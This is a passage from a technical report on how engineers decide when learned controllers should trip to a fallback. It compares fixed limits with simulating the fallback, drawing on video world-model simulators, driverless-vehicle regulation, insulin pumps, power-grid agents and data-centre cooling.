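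Some of the disagreement between simulated and real trials may be due to chance, because a real robot that starts twice from the same position doesn't always finish the same way. Engineers can repeat some of the real trials to find out how often the outcome changes. They also need new pairs of simulated and real trials after retraining, since the new controller may exploit a different error in the simulator.

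Paired trials can't validate very small failure probabilities. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the share of runs that fail only in reality. If none of the 200 pairs had failed only in reality, the 95 percent upper bound on that share would still be 1.5 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3 million real trials, which simulation was supposed to avoid. A simulated estimate of one in a million therefore also depends on the argument that the model's physics and situations are right. Comparing near misses, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle in each run, can give engineers more information per trial than counting failures.

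### Learned video simulators

The world models described in the previous section can also serve as simulators for testing a controller before deployment. The controller chooses its next commands from the predicted camera images. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 in this way for a two-armed robot and compares the adapted model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers.

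The simulator ranked the controllers accurately in 80 familiar combinations of scene and instruction, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team then edited the starting images to add toys, new objects or a coloured background, and recreated the edited scenes in reality. The predictions were again too low, but across the four kinds of change, the predicted and real success rates for the best controller had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means all points lie on a rising straight line.

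The team also looked for unsafe behaviour. In one simulated scene, the robot touched a person's hand as it reached for a block. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt the scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. These examples show that a video simulator can reveal real hazards, but the team doesn't report how many the simulator missed or how many it predicted falsely. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, people had to judge whether each one succeeded, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

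Later papers report even closer agreement between simulated and real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.88, from 20 real and 50 simulated runs per controller. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives 0.983 for six controllers in 90 sessions each. Like the F-15 replay, this second test left part of the loop untested, because the simulator received each controller's sequence of commands and the controller could not react to errors in the predicted images.

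A high correlation can also hide a systematic error. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of controller and task, with this fitted line:

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percent

A controller that succeeds in 10 percent of real attempts would appear to succeed in about 19 percent in the simulator. Before the researchers added failed runs to the training data, the figure would have been 26 percent. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in both video simulators it tested than in reality. The Veo-based simulator underestimated success instead, so engineers can't assume that such simulators err in a particular direction.

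*GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a simulator should preserve the controllers' risk profile as well as their ranking, although its main measure is still the correlation of outcomes. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined failures directly by running five controllers in seven video simulators and comparing the results mainly with those from a conventional simulator. The video simulator that agreed best on success rates had a correlation of 0.60 on that measure, but only 0.05 on the stage of the task at which the controllers failed. Repeated runs in the conventional simulator gave 0.94 and 0.90 on the same measures, so chance explains little of the difference.

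They also selected 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a controller's success rate changed sharply. In 95 percent of the comparisons, the video simulators predicted too small a change. For example, when a bottle was turned another 20 degrees, one controller's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. Two video simulators predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Any of them would have badly misled an engineer trying to find the edge of the safe operating range.

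Zhang and colleagues also compared six of the simulators with a real humanoid robot, but without this test of similar scenes. The simulator that best reproduced where controllers failed when sweeping rubbish had a correlation of 0.47 on that task, but only 0.05 on collecting clothes. Validating a simulator on one task may therefore provide little evidence of its accuracy on another.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, gave video simulators commands that had made a real robot arm fail to move a cup. One simulator, trained only on successful runs, predicted images that looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers then altered successful command sequences, ran them on the robot and added the results to the training data. This reduced the number to 10, and a second training run gave 12.

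Xu and colleagues warn against judging a simulator only by how rarely it mistakes failure for success. On one set of simulated tasks, their model predicted success for just 2.5 percent of failed runs, but it also predicted failure for 99 percent of successful runs. A criterion based on its predictions would have rejected almost every run.

The failures in both studies were unfinished tasks and dropped objects, not injuries. The studies show that video simulators can miss failures, but not how often they miss a danger to people.

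### What regulators of automated driving require

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

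Manufacturers have to show that their test methods are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that this requirement covers the whole simulation toolchain, as well as track and road tests. The evidence supports a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system and report serious events after vehicles enter service, which gives regulators a chance to detect errors that the simulations missed.

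According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and in-service monitoring. Much therefore depends on how well a manufacturer can justify its own simulator. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a separate draft guidance document, which explains frameworks for simulation credibility but adds no new obligations.

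Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The forum adopted two instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which may explain the difference.

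## Comparing and combining limits and simulation on one system

A car driving towards a wall is simple enough to compare the two kinds of criterion by hand. A learned controller drives the car. The fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but it takes half a second to act, and the car keeps its speed until then. From speed v, it needs this distance to stop:

distance = 0.5·v + v²/(2 × 6)

From 20 metres per second, that is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. From 10 metres per second, it is 5 + 8.3, or about 13 metres.

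### Three criteria for the same car

An engineer might start by limiting the commanded acceleration to 3 metres per second squared in either direction, because ordinary driving rarely needs more. A car that coasts into the wall never breaches this limit, since its commanded acceleration stays at zero. But suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the wall, when the learned controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Without the limit, the car would stop about 12 metres short of the wall. With it, the hard braking trips the limit, the brakes release for half a second during the handover, and the car stops only about 2 metres short. If the controller had started braking 5 metres later, tripping the limit would have caused a crash.

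The gap between car and wall is more closely related to the harm. With a 30-metre gap limit, however, the monitor does not trip when the car is 35 metres away at 20 metres per second, even though the fallback can no longer stop it in time. By the time the monitor trips, the car will hit the wall at nearly 13 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the same limit trips 17 metres earlier than necessary, so the car could never park close to the wall.

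The third criterion simulates the fallback in every cycle and trips if the simulated car reaches the wall.

| Situation | Can the fallback still stop the car? | Limit on command | 30 m gap limit | Simulated fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 35 m away, coasting | No, it needs 43 m | Silent | Silent | Trips |
| 20 m/s, 45 m away, braking hard | Yes | Trips | Silent | Silent |
| 10 m/s, 20 m away, coasting | Yes, it needs 13 m | Silent | Trips | Silent |

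Only the simulation is right in all three cases. A trip at 35 metres is too late to prevent the crash, but a monitor that had simulated the fallback throughout the approach would have tripped before the gap fell below 43 metres.

### The same car on a wet road

On a wet road, the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the simulation still uses a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, it accepts a gap of 50 metres as safe. The monitor trips at about 43 metres, and the car hits the wall at 11.5 metres per second. With a gap limit of 65 metres, set from the worst braking the engineers expect, the car would have stopped 5 metres short of the wall.

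That limit works only because the engineers assumed poor braking. A simulation with the same assumption would also stop the car, and it would cause fewer false alarms at low speed. The car needs 17.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second on the wet road, but the fixed limit trips at 65 metres. Above about 21 metres per second, the fixed limit no longer protects the car. On ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 110 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and both criteria would fail.

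The fixed limit needs only a measured distance, so it still works if the speed sensor fails or the simulation software has a bug. Engineers could therefore run both criteria and trip the system if either is breached. This would catch every danger that either criterion detects, but it would keep all the false alarms of the 65-metre limit.

A less restrictive combination uses a limit to check the simulation. Whenever the car brakes hard, the monitor compares the measured deceleration with the predicted one. If the car falls short by more than a set amount, the monitor uses the worst-case braking rate in its simulations from then on. Gentle braking isn't enough for this check, because a wet road that can't support 6 metres per second squared can still support 2, so the monitor should also use the worst-case rate until the car has braked hard.

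### A flight-test monitor against a plain limit

Feldman and colleagues found that a limit on an aircraft's predicted sideways acceleration caused fewer false alarms than a limit on its current sideways acceleration. They also tested a more elaborate monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's predicted state is closer to states from unsafe or safe simulated flights.

In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way for one second and then the other way for one second. The researchers trained the monitor on ten sets of flights and tested it on 500 runs.

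The monitor and the limit on present acceleration were calibrated to the same permitted miss rate, with a warning due a quarter of a second before acceleration reached 0.5 g. Both stayed within that rate. Over a range of permitted miss rates, the monitor gave false alarms in fewer of the safe runs than the limit did.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the acceleration rises by 1 g per second in one dangerous run and by 1.6 g per second in another. A quarter of a second before they reach 0.5 g, the first run is at 0.25 g and the second is at 0.1 g. A limit on the present acceleration must be 0.1 g to catch both in time, so it also trips in every harmless run that passes 0.1 g. The acceleration predicted a quarter of a second ahead is 0.5 g in both dangerous runs, so a limit on the prediction can be much higher.

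The comparison with nearby safe and unsafe states added little. A limit on the predicted acceleration alone did at least as well, although it missed slightly more unsafe runs than it was supposed to. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to averaging over only ten training sets. When they kept the comparison but removed the prediction, the results got worse. They argue that comparing states would be more useful where nobody can reduce the harm to one number, but they haven't tested this. Their simulated aircraft obeyed linear equations, which suits a linear prediction formula. The prediction would probably be less accurate on a real aircraft near its performance limits.

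### Insulin pumps that stop before glucose is low

Manufacturers have replaced a fixed limit with a prediction in insulin pumps that patients wear day and night. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can lower it so far that they lose consciousness or have a seizure. The pump delivers insulin continuously, and a sensor under the skin measures glucose. The pumps in the suspension trials below delivered insulin at programmed rates, so they weren't learned controllers, but their designers also had to decide when the pump should trip to its fallback, which is to stop delivering insulin. Insulin already in the body continues to lower glucose for some time after the pump stops.

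The first automatic pumps stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours if glucose fell below a threshold and the patient didn't respond to the alarm. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains that this makes low glucose less severe but doesn't prevent it. It also reports concerns that false alarms would leave patients with too little insulin, although studies had found only mild effects.

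The American College of Physicians' *Automatic insulin pump interruption reduced nocturnal hypoglycemia* (2013) summarises an industry-funded trial of pumps that suspend insulin when glucose falls to a threshold. For three months, 121 patients used a pump with this feature and 126 used one without it. Patients with suspension averaged 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose per week, compared with 2.2 for those without it. All four patients who had a severe episode were in the group without suspension. After 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours, glucose averaged 93 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is in the normal range. No patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. An unnecessary stop therefore seems to do little harm, so it is acceptable for the limit to trip earlier.

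Later pumps stop insulin before glucose is low. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, one model suspends insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the patient's low limit and the pump predicts that it will fall to 20 mg/dL above that limit within 30 minutes. With a low limit of 70, the pump stops insulin if the reading is below 140 and the prediction is 90 or less. If glucose is falling steadily by 1 mg/dL per minute, the pump stops insulin at 120, 50 minutes before a threshold of 70 would.

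Trials of predictive suspension found large reductions in low glucose:

- Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension*, analysed a randomised trial in patients at high risk of severe episodes. Predictive suspension reduced low-glucose episodes by 73 percent and severe ones by 83 percent. Several of the researchers worked for Medtronic, the pump's manufacturer.
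- Woodhead (2018), in *Insulin pump algorithm reduces hypo episodes in children with T1D*, reports a six-month randomised trial in which predictive suspension halved the exposure of children and teenagers to low glucose. The 154 participants all used pumps with sensors, but the control group had suspension switched off.

*Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* reviews 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension with 1,130 participants in total. Ten were randomised trials. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave three others in-kind support, such as equipment.

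These results don't show how much better prediction is than a threshold, because the control groups had no automatic suspension. The percentages also come from different patients and measures, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

Glucose monitors that alert the patient but don't stop a pump allow a closer comparison. *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance* found that adding a predictive alert reduced low glucose whether users had set their threshold alert at 70 or at 80 mg/dL. Users who set the threshold at 80 also tended to spend less time with low glucose than those who set it at 70. A stricter fixed limit may therefore provide some of the benefit of a prediction, but users chose their own settings, and more careful patients may have chosen the higher one. Few users switched the predictive alert off, so it apparently wasn't a nuisance.

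Predictive suspension also makes false alarms harder to count. In one four-week trial, 40 people used predictive pumps, which suspended insulin 2,322 times, about twice per person per day. After 83 percent of these suspensions, glucose never reached the low limit. Each of those suspensions may have prevented low glucose or been a false alarm, and the pump's log doesn't show which. After 9 percent of the suspensions, glucose still fell to 50 mg/dL or below, so those suspensions came too late or weren't enough.

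### Neural networks that control insulin

*Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a University of Virginia trial in which 15 adult patients stayed at a hotel and used two automatic insulin controllers for 20 hours each. One was an advanced conventional controller that predicts glucose with a model, and the other used a neural network. Glucose was in the target range 87 percent of the time with the conventional controller and 86 percent with the network. The network needed a sixth of the computation. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* adds that glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.8 percent of the time (about 22 minutes in 20 hours) with the conventional controller and 1.9 percent (about 23 minutes) with the network.

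*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later trial of a network that fits in 11 kilobytes. Six adults used it at home for a week and their usual commercial system for another week. With the network, their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.6 percent of the time. In a retrospective check, 99 percent of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and the doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

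Neither trial compared safety criteria, and 21 people are too few to reveal rare failures. But when a network reproduces a conventional algorithm, engineers can check it against that algorithm on recorded data before anyone wears the pump. Agreement shows only that the network copies the algorithm well, including any errors.

A learned controller can also keep fixed limits, the older kind of protection. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error and adds a layer that corrects its insulin doses to keep them in a safe range. Over one day in a simulated patient, the system stopped the insulin when glucose readings were too low.

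### Power-grid agents

A power grid controller can use a limit to decide when to simulate. Each power line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines line loading as the power flow divided by this limit. Operators can reroute power away from an overloaded line by changing which lines, generators and consumers share a connection inside a substation.

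In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues tested learned agents on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. The simulation covers a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. According to *HUGO* (2024), a line disconnects if it stays above 100 percent of its capacity for three consecutive steps. Its power then flows through other lines, which may also overload.

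Their main agent makes no corrective changes while every line is at or below 90 percent. When any line exceeds that, a neural network ranks 2,030 possible changes. The agent simulates them one at a time in ranked order and carries out the first that would bring every line below 90 percent in the next step. If none would, it does nothing. When the grid is calm, the agent returns it to its standard layout if a simulation shows no line would rise above 80 percent.

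An extended version also simulates line failures. It takes the network's ten best suggested changes, simulates each with one line at a time out of service, and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every change would overload a line after some failure, it chooses without considering failures.

The researchers tested the agents on 52 scenarios with 20 random seeds. An agent that never acts scores 0, and completing every scenario earns 80.

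| Agent | Average score | Median survival, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 229 |
| Simulates all 2,030 changes one step ahead and picks the best | 37.9 | 1,014 |
| Network trained only on the best change, then simulation | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Network trained on the results of all changes, then simulation | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| The same, with simulated line failures | 44.4 | 1,299 |

The second agent simulated every option but scored lower than agents that stopped at the first acceptable one. It chose the option that gave the lowest loading five minutes later, even if that left the grid in a bad position afterwards. A substation has a waiting period after each change, so the agent couldn't immediately reverse a poor choice. According to Hassouna and colleagues, the better network learned which changes are often useful, which made up for some of this short-sightedness.

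The evidence for simulating line failures is weak. Adding these simulations raised the average score by 0.6, but scores varied between seeds by 3 to 4 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1, so the gain could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which first takes the median for each scenario, survival rose more, from 1,479 to 1,566 steps. The researchers tested whether the extended agent's advantage over four other agents was statistically significant, but they did not test its advantage over the same agent without the extra simulation.

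A software fix had a larger effect on one of the older agents. The simulator had been rejecting changes at any substation next to a disconnected line, because the commands also tried to reconnect that line. When Hassouna and colleagues corrected the commands, that agent's average score rose from 37.1 to 39.4. Engineers who compare criteria should first check that the system carries out the commands as intended.

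The 90 percent limit saves computation, but it can delay the failure simulation. If every line is at 85 percent, losing one could push several others above 100 percent, yet the extended agent would not simulate that failure until a line passed 90 percent. Engineers could run the failure simulation all the time, or at least whenever the weather makes a line failure more likely.

Even the best agent typically kept the grid running for only about four and a half days. The grid was simulated and the forecasts came from the same platform, so the results provide little evidence of how the agents would perform with an inaccurate model. Hassouna and colleagues intend their system to advise human operators, who would make the final decision.

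### Google's learned cooling control

Google has cooled its data centres using a learned controller with limits and a fallback. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The system discards low-confidence actions and those that break the operators' safety limits, then sends the best remaining action to the data centre. The local control system there checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

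If the learned system violates a safety limit, control passes automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time and return to conventional rules. The system initially saved 12 percent of the energy needed per unit of cooling, and about 30 percent nine months later. Google had restricted it to a narrow operating range, which reduced the possible savings. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the limits blocked an action or the fallback took over, so their results show that the combination worked but not which safeguards it needed.

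*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) because the published sources don't establish whether it was predictive control. But the system's networks were trained on data, so the same safety questions apply. The survey does count a later system in two commercial buildings as reinforcement learning, and notes that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

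Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe those experiments, which lasted three months each. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on quantities that the actions would affect, such as water temperature. It first generated up to 100,000 actions that met the 59 limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the effects of each action over the next 15 minutes. An action passed if it met this condition for each upper limit:

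average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

If the limit is 45°F, an average prediction of 44.2 with a spread of 0.6 passes, because the total is 44.8. With a spread of 1.0, the total is 45.2 and the controller discards the action. The margin grows when the networks disagree, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all ten make.

If no action passed, or if a measured quantity broke its limit by more than a set tolerance, the building's conventional rules took over. An operator then had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

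The researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and the conventional rules. After they adjusted for weather and cooling demand, the learned controller used 9 percent less energy in one building and 13 percent less in the other. They report how often it met the 24 limits for only one building, where it met them most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. They couldn't test each safeguard separately, because the weather and equipment kept changing and each test would have taken too long.

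Operation revealed problems with both the limits and the predictions. Some limits conflicted, so at times no action passed and the learned controller had to give up control. Others were so tight that the conventional rules broke them too. The team found some of these when it compared the two controllers' decisions and saw the conventional rules take actions that the learned controller wasn't allowed to take. Engineers can make a similar comparison before deployment by checking a trusted controller's past commands against a new criterion and treating each rejected command as a possible false alarm.

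At first, the networks' predictions of a command's effects often didn't depend on the command. The conventional rules had produced most of the data and rarely varied their commands, so a network could predict accurately from the weather and cooling demand alone. But such a network gives the same prediction for a safe command and a dangerous one. The team detected this by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what the engineers expected. They then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when the learned controller ran the system, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional rules.

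The team also kept fixed rules for the number of chillers, the machines that cool the water. A chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours. Without this rule, the controller might have switched off a chiller that the building would need an hour later, because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

A limit on a command can block a harmless action. In one system, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's sensor read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get water at 45°F. A 45°F limit on the setting would have blocked this harmless setting. But if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water that was too warm until the networks adapted to the change. A separate limit on the measured water temperature would detect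 the problem.

### Choosing between them

The considerations below can favor different criteria. For example, engineers may have a poor model of the plant but a fallback that works only from certain states. They can simulate the fallback with pessimistic values, or restrict where the controller may operate, as Google did, until a simpler criterion is safe. They can use the earlier break-even formula to estimate how many false alarms they can accept.

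| Consideration | A fixed limit is enough if | Simulate the fallback if | Use both if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model | Engineers know the worst case but haven't measured the model's error | They have measured the error over the whole rollout and can add it as a margin | The model is accurate only in some conditions, and a limit can detect when those change |
| Time available | Harm could follow before a rollout finishes | The rollout finishes in time, or the plant can follow an already checked plan meanwhile | A limit can stop sudden faults while the rollout checks slower ones |
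| Reversibility of harm | Harm is easy to undo and false alarms cost little | Harm is permanent, but tripping too early is also costly | Harm is permanent and an early trip is safe, so either criterion may trip |
| Safety of the fallback | It works from every state that the limit allows | It works only from some states, which depend on speed or surroundings | It could fail in ways that the model leaves out but a limit would catch |
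| Need for independent checks | Reviewers must be able to check the criterion by hand | Reviewers can test the simulator against recordings of the fallback | One fault could disable the simulation, so the limit needs its own sensor and processor |
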